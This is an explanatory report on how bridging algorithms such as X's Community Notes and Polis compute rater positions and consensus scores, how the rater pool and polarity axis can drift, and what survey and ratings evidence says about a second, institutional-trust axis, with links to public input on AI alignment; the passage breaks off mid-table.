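# Drift of the Polarity Axis and the Rater Pool in Bridging Algorithms

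## What bridging algorithms do and what can drift

A bridging algorithm is a scoring method that rewards an item when people who usually disagree both approve of it. Most online rating systems instead count approval or predict which items will draw the most clicks and replies. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) gave the idea of bridging its general form in *Bridging Systems*. Their goal was to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides without trying to make everyone believe the same things. They treated bridging as a matter of degree, so any system that directs attention does more or less of it. The best-known working example is Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections and context to one another's posts.

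### Why a count of votes was not enough

In a plain majority vote, the side with more voters decides the outcome. Twitter had this problem in the pilot version of Community Notes, which opened in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. The pilot displayed the note with the most "helpful" ratings, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a descriptive study of the program's first four years. Contributors tended to rate notes by their own party's supporters as helpful and to flag the other party's posts as misleading, and counting ratings does not correct for this.

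An early algorithm required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", but a note needed only five ratings to receive a status. With five ratings, all of them had to be "helpful", so five like-minded people could publish a note by themselves. One opponent among the first six raters could hold a note back until more ratings came in. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Birdwatch*, which presents the replacement they built at Twitter, that outside researchers had found the rule open to coordinated abuse.

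A bridging algorithm infers each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings, then discounts approval that the viewpoint predicts. X's *Introduction* to Community Notes describes the rule as requiring agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings. Meta, which now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, explains the logic on its *Community Notes* page with an example of three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football videos helpful, while Maria rates all five not helpful. Later, all three approve of a new note about the championship. Alex and Harshita were expected to agree, so Maria's approval is the informative part.

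Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on representative samples of Twitter users, who each saw randomly chosen notes. Respondents of differing political affiliations more reliably found notes helpful when the algorithm had chosen them than when the 84% rule had. On the live platform, people who saw the selected notes were also less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to. Because the method selects for agreement, a plainly correct note can fail if one side dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking in several languages, suggests that the system may neglect verifiable but contentious claims for this reason.

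### How Community Notes works for its users

Contributors are volunteers. To join, a person needs at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and no recent violations of the platform's rules. Newcomers can only rate notes. Each has a "rating impact" score, which rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually receives and falls when it doesn't. At a score of five, the contributor can start writing notes on any post. This gives newcomers who want to write some reason to rate according to the status they expect a note to receive.

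Raters mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The algorithm uses these ratings to give each note a status of Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Everyone on X can see notes with Helpful status, but only contributors can see the rest. X says its own teams cannot edit any notes.

Most notes never get out of the undecided state. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 11.97% reached helpful status and 2.81% ended as not helpful. The other 85.22% lacked enough ratings from a diverse enough set of people. (Roughly a quarter of all notes argue the reverse, that a post needs no note, and contributors do not intend those for the public.)

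A note's status can also change after it appears, because X recalculates it as ratings arrive. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a case in which an account called Shadow of Ezra posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed a note refuting this the same day, and about three hours later it received Helpful status. Shadow of Ezra then asked the 160,000-plus subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. After about 24 hours, the note had gone back to Needs More Ratings. The timing suggests that the campaign caused the change but doesn't prove it, since other people could also rate the note that day.

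### Polis

Polis, an open-source platform that organisers have used for consultations on digital policy in Taiwan, also looks for agreement across groups, but uses a different method. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on those of others. The software puts the votes into a table and reduces it to two dimensions, so that people who vote alike land close together. It then sorts the participants into clusters and ranks statements by "group-informed consensus", a score that is high only when people agree across the clusters. A statement that is popular in the biggest cluster but unpopular in a small one therefore scores low. X's Community Notes algorithm places people along a continuous scale instead of in clusters, so it doesn't have to determine where one camp ends and another begins. Each Polis conversation covers one issue for a limited time, while Community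 Notes runs indefinitely and covers whatever its contributors choose to write about.

### A running score as public input on AI

The lack of a closing date appeals to people who want the public to have a say in how AI systems behave. Some developers train their models on a "constitution", a plain-text document of values and rules. Collective Constitutional AI, which the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran with Anthropic, was one attempt to involve the public in writing such a document. CIP's *Community Models* describes it as a deliberative process among a representative sample of Americans. An exercise of that kind captures the public's views only at the time it takes place.

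Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that a document developers finalize at training time will eventually misrepresent the society it is meant to represent, because values, uses and model capabilities all change. They want a deliberative body to revise the document on a schedule and keep minority wordings in the text beside the majority's.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind reached a related conclusion by simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that learns that person's past values and pulls them back towards those values, while social conditions drift slowly and occasionally jump. If the strength of the pull never adapts, people can end up stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, which the paper calls value lock-in. Because this result follows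 from rules the researchers wrote into the model, it shows that lock-in is possible but not how large it is likely to be.

Both are arguments for updating. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, had already proposed a way to do this in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). Tang considers Community Notes the better model for aligning AI because its volunteers surface only what people with differing views find helpful. Tang suggests a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which rewards a model for output that people with opposing views find reasonable. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) uses the same name for a narrower plan to train note-writing models on the program's open record of notes and ratings. In a talk, Tang also sketched a faster loop, in which an interactive poll would set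 the agenda, about 40 people would deliberate face to face, and developers would use the record of their conversation to realign the model. Tang said that completing the whole cycle in less than 24 hours would result in "continuously integrating deliberation".

Unlike a survey every year or two, a running score has no gaps between waves, and the participants themselves supply the questions. But a change in the score can't be read as a change in public opinion, because the rest of the set-up isn't held fixed. A pollster who draws a fresh random sample each year can read the difference between two years that way, give or take sampling error. Tang's own showcase from Taiwan illustrates the difference. To decide what to do about AI-generated scam advertisements, the organisers sent 200,000 random text messages and brought together 447 people who mirrored the population by age, education, region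 and occupation, whereas Community Notes takes whoever signs up.

### What can change under the score

While a bridging algorithm keeps producing scores, the pool of raters can change, as can the opinions of those who stay, the items they rate, and the direction of the axis along which the algorithm arranges raters.

The rater pool is the set of people whose ratings enter the calculation at a given time. In Community Notes, where contributors are self-selected, it grew from 7,544 raters in the first 45 weeks to more than a million contributors by March 2025. Early on, most notes were on posts by users whom researchers estimated to lean liberal. Mohammadi and colleagues report from earlier studies that posts by Republicans became the more likely target as the contributor base broadened. Changes in who was posting, and what, could account for some of that shift, so it is suggestive evidence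 at best. The pool that matters for any single note is far smaller. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes that became helpful in early 2025 did so within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission, so the outcome depends a good deal on who happens to be online or who arrives from a Telegram channel.

The opinions of raters who stay in the pool can change, either gradually or in sudden jumps like those Tomašev and colleagues modelled. People who consult the public hope to detect this kind of change, but ratings are an imperfect measure of it. For example, a contributor who learns what sort of note usually succeeds, and rates to match, will produce different ratings even if their opinions stay the same.

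The items being rated also change constantly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes reporting scams, frauds and impersonations reached helpful status. Around the 2024 US presidential election, only 6.9% of election-related notes did, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. A month with more notes about scams and fewer about politics would therefore raise the share of notes that the public sees, even if every contributor's standards stayed the same. Contributors mostly rate notes they come across in ordinary use of the platform, so the mix also depends on what is in their feeds. AI systems now write some of the notes, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of them. The items would change even more for a score of AI behaviour, since each new model gives people different answers to judge.

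The polarity axis is the line, learned from ratings alone, on which the algorithm places raters and notes so that raters who judge alike sit close together. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) confirms that X uses a single axis. In the United States it runs roughly from left to right because that disagreement best explains the ratings there, not because anyone at X chose it. Ovadya and Thorburn describe any such model of who agrees with whom as a snapshot at one point in time. If another disagreement came to explain more of the ratings, the axis could shift to reflect it, and two people whom the algorithm had treated as opponents could end up close together.

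The polarity axis turns only if the raters, their opinions, the items or X's code change first. Axis drift still deserves separate attention because it also affects notes that were not involved in that change.

Meta's example of three football viewers can show how the axis drifts. Suppose Alex and Maria, who disagreed on all five early notes, both approve of a note about ticket prices, and Harshita does not rate it. Their approval crosses the only recorded divide, so the note goes up. Over the following week, posts about video refereeing bring in twenty new notes. Alex and Maria give the same rating on every one, and Harshita gives the opposite. Alex and Maria have now agreed on 21 notes and disagreed on five, so an algorithm with a single axis will put them on the same side of it. Their shared position now predicts their approval of the ticket note, so the note's score falls and the note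 may come down. This happens even though nobody has joined or left and none of the three has changed their mind about ticket prices.

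## How the polarity axis and the consensus score are computed

In the football example, the ticket note came down because a bridging algorithm calculates the raters' positions and the notes' scores together, from a single table of ratings, so new ratings anywhere in the table can change an old note's score. Wojcik and colleagues designed this calculation for Community Notes in 2022, and X still uses its core. Meta does too, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026) by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, four of whom work on X's program. Both companies add further checks against abuse and coordinated rating.

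### The table of ratings

The table has one row per rater and one column per note. A "helpful" rating is entered as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The 2022 formula had only 1 and 0, and contributors still rarely choose "somewhat helpful", which made up 3.1% of the 126.9 million ratings that Selvam and colleagues examined in data from January 2025. The algorithm skips the cell if a person has not rated a note, so a missing rating doesn't count as disapproval. Nearly all the cells are empty. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) report in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that a typical rater scores under 1% of notes.

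Two or three ratings are not enough to place a person or a note, so the algorithm drops notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. Dropping a rater can leave a note with fewer than five ratings, so the refit of the model in *Two Fault Lines* repeats the filter until it removes nothing more. In the early data that Wojcik and colleagues used, the filter cut the notes from 15,368 to 7,088 and removed more than half of the raters, leaving 3,261. It removed less than a quarter of the ratings, because most of the excluded raters had rated very few notes.

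### The formula

The algorithm then looks for a small set of numbers that reproduces the table as closely as possible. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's consensus score + (rater's position × note's position)

The general average reflects how generous ratings are across the whole table. Each rater has one leniency number, which is higher for people who approve of most things. Each rater and each note also has a position on the polarity axis, with zero as neutral. The product of the two positions is added to the predicted rating, and it is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. For a note at 0.5, this adds 0.2 to the predicted rating of someone at 0.4 and subtracts 0.2 from that of someone at −0.4. For a rater at zero, the product is always zero, so the note's position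 makes no difference.

The consensus score is the approval left over after the other terms have accounted for what they can. Statisticians call this method matrix factorization, because it approximates a large table by multiplying a few numbers per row by a few numbers per column. They call the positions "factors" and the remaining terms, including the consensus score, "intercepts". Film recommendation services made the method popular. They use the match between a viewer's position and a film's to offer people more of what they like, whereas Community Notes discards that match.

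Nobody supplies any of these numbers in advance. The algorithm starts from rough values, compares its predictions with the actual ratings, and adjusts all the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the following total, over and over:

total = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × sum of the squared general average, leniencies and consensus scores + 0.03 × sum of the squared positions

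Because the errors are squared, one large miss adds more to the total than several small ones. The other two parts are penalties that keep values small unless the ratings support larger ones, which limits overfitting to a handful of ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose the general average and all leniencies are zero, and every rater's position is already fixed at +1 or −1. Three raters at +1 mark a note helpful, and one at −1 marks it not helpful. Raw approval is 75%.

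Let *s* be the note's consensus score and *p* its position. The model fits the three supporters exactly when *s* + *p* = 1, and the opponent exactly when *s* − *p* = 0. Ignoring the penalties, the only solution is *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5. The number of raters on each side does not change this, so thirty supporters and one opponent would also give a consensus score of 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues describe the same step as subtracting the value predicted by the rater's position from each rating, then averaging what remains. Each supporter gave 1 and position predicted 0.5, which leaves 0.5. The opponent gave 0 and position predicted −0.5, which also leaves 0.5.

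Now let a fifth person rate the note helpful. Raw approval rises to 80% whoever this person is, but the consensus score depends on where they stand:

| Position of the fifth rater | Raw approval | Consensus score | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (the note's own side) | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 (neutral) | 80% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| −1 (the other side) | 80% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Approval from an opponent adds the most, while another supporter from the note's own side adds nothing. In a real run the raters' positions are also estimates, so the fifth rating would slightly change the algorithm's estimate of that rater's position, which would in turn affect every other note the rater has rated.

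### Why the heavier penalty matters

The example had a single solution because people from both sides had rated the note. Often only one side has rated a note. If five people at +1 all rate a note helpful, any values of *s* and *p* that satisfy *s* + *p* = 1 fit the ratings equally well, so the penalties determine the split between consensus and position.

The penalty is 0.15 for explaining the approval entirely by consensus (*s* = 1) and 0.03 for explaining it entirely by position (*p* = 1). Because the first penalty is five times the second, the total is lowest when *p* is five times *s*, which gives a consensus score of about 0.17 and a position of about 0.83. If the two penalties were equal, the note would have a consensus score of 0.5 with no approval from the other side. Since notes need 0.40 to go public, the choice of penalties determines whether unanimous approval from one camp is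 enough.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered publishing a poor note worse than missing a good one, given the risk to the community and to Twitter's reputation. They also wanted the positions to explain as much of the variation as possible before the consensus scores explained any of it.

The penalties also change the results of the four-person example slightly. With the penalty counted once for the note, the consensus score falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and the position rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Selvam and colleagues put the penalty inside the sum over ratings, so it is counted once for every rating, which gives a consensus score of 0.43 and a position of 0.52.

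### The limits for publication

A note needs a consensus score of at least 0.40 to receive Helpful status. According to *Two Fault Lines*, the deployed system also requires its position to be within 0.5 of the neutral point. The four-person note meets the score requirement under both versions of the penalty but fails because its position is just over 0.5 from neutral.

The position limit matters more than that near miss suggests. Most raters are closer to neutral than the +1 and −1 in the example; Selvam and colleagues treat −0.5 to 0.5 as covering the majority. Suppose every rater of a note is at 0.5 and all of them approve. The explanation with the smallest penalty is then a consensus score approaching 0.44 and a position of about 1.1. The score is above 0.40 without any opponent's approval, and the position limit blocks the note. In real data, the general average also absorbs some of the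 approval, so scores are lower than in these examples.

The 2022 version marked a note Not Helpful if its score was −0.08 or lower. In X's current code, the limit is −0.05 for a note at the neutral point and falls by 0.8 for each unit of distance from it, so a note at 0.5 has to score −0.45 or less. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes another route to Not Helpful, which X added in February 2025. This rule applies when at least three raters on each side of zero have rated the note, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. Because it counts raters on each side, it depends on where zero falls.

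A note with Helpful status keeps it until its score drops 0.01 below the threshold, which stops notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing. X locks the status when the note is about two weeks old.

The real system has many more rules, but the basic formula accounts for most of its decisions between good and bad notes. *Two Fault Lines* refit a one-axis model on public data and found that a randomly chosen note that X had published had a higher consensus score than a randomly chosen note that X had rejected 99.3% of the time. The figure was 88% when published notes were compared with all unpublished notes, most of which were undecided. A note's position on the axis, by itself, did no better than chance at telling published notes from rejected ones.

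### What the ratings do not settle

Some features of the result are arbitrary, because different sets of numbers can predict the same ratings. The simplest example is the sign of the axis. The product is 0.2 for a rater at +0.4 and a note at +0.5, and also for a rater at −0.4 and a note at −0.5. Multiplying every position by −1 changes no prediction, penalty or consensus score. A positive position therefore has no fixed political meaning, as Goyal and colleagues caution. Anyone comparing two runs has to align the signs first, or every rater may appear to have changed sides.

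A partial flip does more damage. Suppose that Brazilian and American contributors rarely rate the same notes. The ratings show who disagrees with whom within each group, but they give little indication of which end of the Brazilian axis corresponds to which end of the American one. One run might place the Brazilian left beside the American left, and the next might place it beside the American right. Scores for notes rated by only one group would hardly change. For a note rated by both groups, the same approvals could look like agreement across camps in one run and support from a single camp in the other. X encountered this problem, and its refitting routine includes a fix.

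The predictions don't determine the scale of the axis either, because doubling every rater's position and halving every note's leaves them unchanged. The penalties set the scale, since they are larger for lopsided values than for balanced ones. The 0.5 limit on a note's position is therefore in units that depend on the fit.

A model with two axes gives each rater and each note a pair of positions, but the ratings don't determine the direction of the axes. Take a rater at (1, 0) and a note at (0.5, 0). Multiplying their positions on each axis and adding the results gives 0.5. Rotating both by 45 degrees puts the rater at about (0.71, 0.71) and the note at about (0.35, 0.35), which again gives 0.5. Someone therefore has to choose, after the fit, which axis to call "left to right". *Two Fault Lines* rotates the positions until the first axis points along the direction in which the notes vary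 most. The spread along the two axes was fairly close, at 717 and 619. Even so, when the researchers resampled the notes at random 400 times, the main axis typically moved by only 0.14 degrees. This test measures sampling noise within one snapshot, not how far the axis would turn if different people rated or a new subject came up.

Where zero falls on the axis is also ambiguous, and unlike a change of sign, a change of zero affects which notes go up.

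### Raters with few ratings

The penalty on a rater's position is fixed, while each new rating adds evidence about that position through its error term. The model therefore pulls people with few ratings harder towards zero than people with many. Goyal and colleagues compare the penalty to a prior belief that everyone is neutral until their ratings indicate otherwise.

The strength of the pull depends on both which notes and how many notes a person has rated. If the notes' scores and positions are held fixed, the penalized position is the unpenalized one multiplied by *S* / (*S* + 0.03), where *S* is the sum of the squared positions of the notes the person rated. Someone with ten ratings on notes at ±0.5 has an *S* of 2.5 and keeps 99% of their position, while someone with ten ratings on mild notes at ±0.05 has an *S* of 0.025 and keeps only 45%. Ratings of uncontroversial notes are weak evidence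 of which side a person is on, so the model keeps people who rate mainly those notes nearer the middle. These figures count the penalty once per rater, as X does, according to *Two Fault Lines*. If the penalty counted again with every rating, occasional and frequent raters would face the same pull.

Without the pull, a few odd ratings could place a newcomer at one end of the axis. But the pull also makes a committed partisan with a thin record look half neutral, and the table above shows that a neutral rater's approval counts for more than another approval from the note's own side. If the fifth rater in the example really belongs at +1 but the model has placed them at 0.45, their approval raises the consensus score from 0.50 to 0.56. At the correct position, the score would have stayed at 0.50. Goyal and colleagues call the pull both a strength and a vulnerability for this reason.

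### Two fits with a filter in between

After its first fit, the algorithm uses the scores to give every note a provisional status, then checks each rater against those statuses. In the 2022 version, at least 66% of a rater's checked ratings had to match. The check counted only the first five ratings on a note, and only if they were made within 48 hours of the note's creation. X publishes ratings with a 48-hour delay, so people could not raise their match rate by copying an outcome they had already seen. X later widened the eligible ratings to any made before the note first received a decided status. Contributors who had also written notes faced a further test, based on how those notes had fared.

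The algorithm then discards the ratings of everyone who failed and fits the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings in the early data. The final rater pool therefore consists of people whose judgement usually agreed with the provisional consensus. The axis from the first fit helps determine whose ratings shape the axis in the next fit.

According to Community Notes, the main model still worked this way in 2025. X also runs the same model on subsets of the ratings, split by region and by topic. X doesn't apply the filter to the topic models, because it would leave them with too few ratings.

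### How often X refits the model

X keeps the scoring code and its documentation in a public repository. Scoring has two parts, which run separately. Prescoring fits raters and notes together, filters the raters and fits again. Final scoring applies the rater positions from prescoring to the latest ratings. X's *Open-source code* page says that each part runs "as often as possible" on the most recent data. To reproduce a production result exactly, the page advises giving prescoring data that is one hour older than the data for final scoring, but says this makes very little difference.

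Final scoring adjusts only the notes and keeps the general average and every rater's position and leniency fixed. New ratings can therefore change a note's score at the next final scoring run, but they cannot change a rater's position or leniency until prescoring finishes again. Final scoring also ignores ratings from anyone prescoring has not yet placed, such as new raters.

Prescoring first fits the model on a smaller set of ratings from one large group of contributors that X has designated, rather than starting from the positions that the previous prescoring run produced. This set includes only notes that received at least five ratings from the group and at least 75% of all their ratings from it. The results become the starting values for the fit on the full table. X's engineers added this step because, without it, parts of the data with little overlap between raters could flip relative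 to each other from run to run. The starting values steer the search towards one of several nearly equal solutions, but the fit can still move to a different axis if the ratings in the full table favour it strongly enough.

The axis in one run does not inherit its direction from the previous run, but successive runs share most of their data. The files that X offers for download go back to the launch in January 2021, and X says that running its code on them reproduces the production scores. Years of old ratings therefore influence the axis in every run, and a new week's ratings are a small addition. The code also stops a production run if the error after the first full fit exceeds 0.16. This check would catch a failed fit but not a good fit whose axis pointed somewhere new, because that fit would also have a low error.

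### Why X uses a single axis

X chooses the number of axes in the model, called its rank. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second axis and found that the typical error on ratings the model had not seen fell from 0.076 to 0.073. They judged the gain too small to justify a model that was harder to interpret and replicate, but expected to add axes as the contributor base grew. X's documentation still gives "to avoid overfitting" as the reason for using one axis, meaning that a model with more axes may fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Selvam and colleagues say only that X keeps one axis "for practical reasons".

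Wojcik and colleagues fitted about 124,000 ratings, while *Two Fault Lines* fitted 212.9 million from the June 2026 release, roughly 1,700 times as many. The evidence for fitting extra axes has grown much less, because each axis adds one number to estimate for every rater and every note. The average has risen from 38 to about 199 ratings per rater, and from 18 to about 91 per note. That is around five times as much evidence for each position, and less for a typical contributor, since a small minority casts most of the ratings. Goyal and colleagues still worry that additional axes would fit noise and make the consensus scores less stable.

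X has continued to change other parts of the system. In November 2025 it began piloting a new way of combining note scores, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The scorers that X has added to the basic model also use one axis, according to *Two Fault Lines*.

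## What the learned axis measures and what it leaves out

The Community Notes formula contains no information about political parties, and X's main model now fits its single axis to ratings from many countries at once. People often describe the axis as a measure of American partisanship, with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other, which is a natural guess because Twitter built and tested the system in the United States. Comparing the axis with outside data on people's politics can show what it correlates with, and fitting the same ratings with extra axes can show which disagreements it misses.

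### Party in the United States

Allen, Martel and Rand measured how strongly party affected ratings during the Birdwatch pilot. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats rated 83.1% of other Democrats' fact-checks helpful, but only 43.3% of Republicans'. Republicans rated 87.1% of other Republicans' fact-checks helpful, but only 25.9% of Democrats'. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to flag the other side's tweets. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and in 86% of cases at least one of them agreed that the tweet was misleading.

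Those figures describe a small, early group of American volunteers and don't involve the learned axis. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested the axis itself, using their March 2025 data. X does not reveal which accounts its raters use, so the researchers could not look up a rater's politics. Instead, they looked at the people whose posts the notes were correcting. Those people's accounts are public, and the politicians a person follows are a good guide to that person's views.

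The researchers collected the followers of members of parliament in 23 countries, keeping accounts that followed at least three members and had at least 25 followers. They then mapped these accounts using correspondence analysis, a statistical method that placed accounts close together if they followed the same politicians. The first direction of the map, which best explains who follows whom, serves as an estimate of the country's main political divide. The researchers also used the Global Party Survey, in which experts score political parties, to place each account on a left–right scale and on an "anti-elite" scale, which covers criticism of elites and institutions. None of these scales used Community Notes ratings. The final comparison covered the 13 countries where at least a thousand accounts had both a place on the map and a note on one of their posts.

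In the United States, the axis closely matched party. Of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress, 95.0% were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. A note that corrects a Republican appeals mostly to raters on the left, so the model places it on their side. The match was looser for posts by politicians' followers. Among accounts that followed at least ten members of Congress, 85.1% of notes on posts by those who mostly followed Republicans were on the expected side, as were 82.2% of notes on posts by those who mostly followed Democrats.

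This comparison works only for posts that were still online when the researchers collected them. By then, 33.4% of posts with a Helpful note had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of other posts with notes. Another check avoids this problem by using the sources that notes cite. Ad Fontes Media, which rates the political bias of news outlets, had scored 109 American outlets that each appeared in at least 100 notes. Contributors who cited outlets with scores further to the right tended to be closer to the right-wing end of the axis, with a correlation of 0.744 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

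The common claim is largely correct for the United States, but these data can't show whether the American axis includes some distrust of elites as well as left and right. For American accounts, the left–right scale and the anti-elite scale predicted a note's side equally well, probably because Congress has essentially two parties, so any scale calibrated on parties runs between the same two points.

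### The main divide in 13 countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared countries using the AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that a given political scale correctly orders two randomly chosen accounts, one whose notes mostly fall on the positive side of the axis and one whose notes mostly fall on the negative side. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ordering would score 1. The AUC for each country's main divide averaged 0.81 across the 13 countries.

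| Country | Main divide | Left–right | Anti-elite | Left–right and anti-elite together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The axis tracks the main divide in a country's politics, which is not always left against right. The researchers single out Japan and Brazil as places where the axis also lines up with attitudes towards elites. In Brazil, however, adding the anti-elite scale to the left–right scale raises the AUC only from 0.73 to 0.77, and in Japan it adds nothing. The link is much clearer in Argentina, where left–right views predict a note's side poorly and anti-elite views predict it as well as the main divide does.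 In France, the anti-elite scale predicts poorly. Brazil's main divide also predicts better than both survey scales combined, which suggests that raters there disagree about something neither scale captures.

In every country, notes on right-leaning posts fell on the same side of zero. The formula doesn't guarantee this, as the example of Brazilian and American contributors showed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain the common orientation by the overlap between countries' raters, most of which involves the United States. Of the people who had rated at least one Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. The overlap keeps the axis consistent across borders, but the algorithm therefore places many Japanese raters partly by how they rate notes on American posts.

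The study covers only accounts that follow politicians, and it tests which side of zero a note falls on but not how far out. It also treats four years of ratings as a single snapshot, so it shows what the axis matched in March 2025 but not whether the match was better or worse a year earlier.

### How often the main divide is left against right

If the axis follows a country's main divide, it matters how many countries divide mainly along left and right. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines nine international survey programs and 23 national election studies, with 1.14 million respondents in total. The surveys ask different questions, so the paper uses the 134 questions that appear in more than one program to place everyone on four common scales: social liberalism, economic left–right, commitment to democracy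 and anti-elite sentiment.

They could measure all four scales in 81 countries. For each country, they found the scale on which its people were most spread out relative to the people of other countries. In 42 countries that scale was social liberalism or economic left–right. In the other 39 it was commitment to democracy (25 countries) or anti-elite sentiment (14), neither of which a left–right scale covers. Iraq, for example, ranks at the 14th percentile of countries for division on social issues and the 15th on economic ones, but at the 93rd on anti-elite sentiment. A left–right scale would make it look like a country in agreement.

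The ranking is relative, so a country can count as most divided over democracy without democracy being what its citizens argue about most. The scales also vary in quality. When the researchers refit them in five world regions, the questions on anti-elite sentiment worked much the same everywhere, but those on social liberalism did not. Commitment to democracy, which accounts for 25 of the 39 countries, had too few shared questions to be checked this way. The figure of 39 therefore suggests that such countries are common, but it is not a precise count.

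The evidence is more solid on whether social and economic views go together, as a left–right axis assumes, because the comparison uses answers only from within each country. In the United States, the correlation between a person's social and economic positions is 0.70, the highest of the 83 countries with enough data. One axis therefore summarizes opinion best in the country where Twitter developed its one-axis model. The median correlation is −0.015, so in a typical country you can infer almost nothing about someone's economic views from their social ones. In Austria the correlation is −0.47, which means that social conservatives there tend to be on the economic left.

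Community Notes raters probably look more one-dimensional than survey respondents, because they are volunteers who mostly judge political posts and so are likely to be more interested in politics than the average citizen. Among Americans, the correlation between social and economic views rises from 0.15 in the third of people least interested in politics to 0.54 in the most interested third. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern in the other countries where the two kinds of view are correlated, but in the large majority of countries even the most interested third showed no link. A single axis may therefore fit politically interested Americans but not their counterparts in most other countries.

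### Evidence for a second axis

Surveys can suggest that a second divide exists among the public, but testing whether it affects how people judge notes requires the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* fits the basic Community Notes formula with zero, one, two and three axes to 98% of the ratings, then uses each version to predict the remaining 2%. With no axes, the model uses only how lenient each rater is and how much raters like each note. Testing on unseen ratings guards against overfitting, which X gives as its reason for using one axis.

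The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, was 0.3771 with no axes and 0.3085 with one. A second axis lowered it to 0.2899, a gain about a quarter as large as the first. A third axis lowered it only to 0.2892. The researchers repeated the comparison between one and two axes on five random splits of the data, and the second axis lowered the error by at least 0.015 each time.

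They ran this comparison on 55.7 million ratings from July 2026 because X's public release had shrunk and the much larger June file was no longer available. They had already compared up to two axes on the June data, though, and the second axis reduced the error by 0.0152 there as well.

A control run shows why predicting unseen ratings is the right test of a second axis. The researchers kept the record of who had rated which note but shuffled the rating values at random, which destroyed any real pattern of agreement. When they fit two axes to this noise, each accounted for half of the variation in note positions. On the real June ratings, the split was 57% to 43%. These shares alone could therefore make a second axis look important when it had captured nothing. On the shuffled ratings, the two-axis model predicted unseen ratings no better than a model without axes.

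The second axis could still reflect only the topics of notes, such as vaccines, and not differences among raters. To test this, the researchers removed all notes on COVID and vaccines and on Ukraine and Russia, the two topics furthest out on the second axis. They then learned every rater's position on both axes from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics, such as immigration, guns and scams. They held those positions fixed, fit the scores and positions of the removed notes on half of those notes' ratings, and predicted the other half.

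| Ratings to predict | No axes | First axis only | Both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The second position helped more than the first on both topics, although the model had learned it without any notes on them. When the researchers shuffled the second positions among raters, the benefit vanished. Neither subject matter nor differences in how contentious the notes are can explain this, because the model has to predict which raters will like a given note. A person's ratings of immigration or scam notes contain information about how they will judge a vaccine note, and one axis captures only part of it.

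### Whether the second axis is trust in institutions

The evidence that a second axis exists is stronger than the evidence about what it measures. The researchers call it institutional trust, meaning trust in sources such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. They infer this mainly from where different topics fall on the axis.

| Topic of note | Average distance from zero, first axis | Average position, second axis | Published |
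|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.267 | −0.046 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.307 | −0.195 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 0.431 | −0.034 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.438 | −0.194 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.483 | −0.086 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.495 | −0.047 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.530 | −0.025 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.403 | −0.091 | 6.3% |

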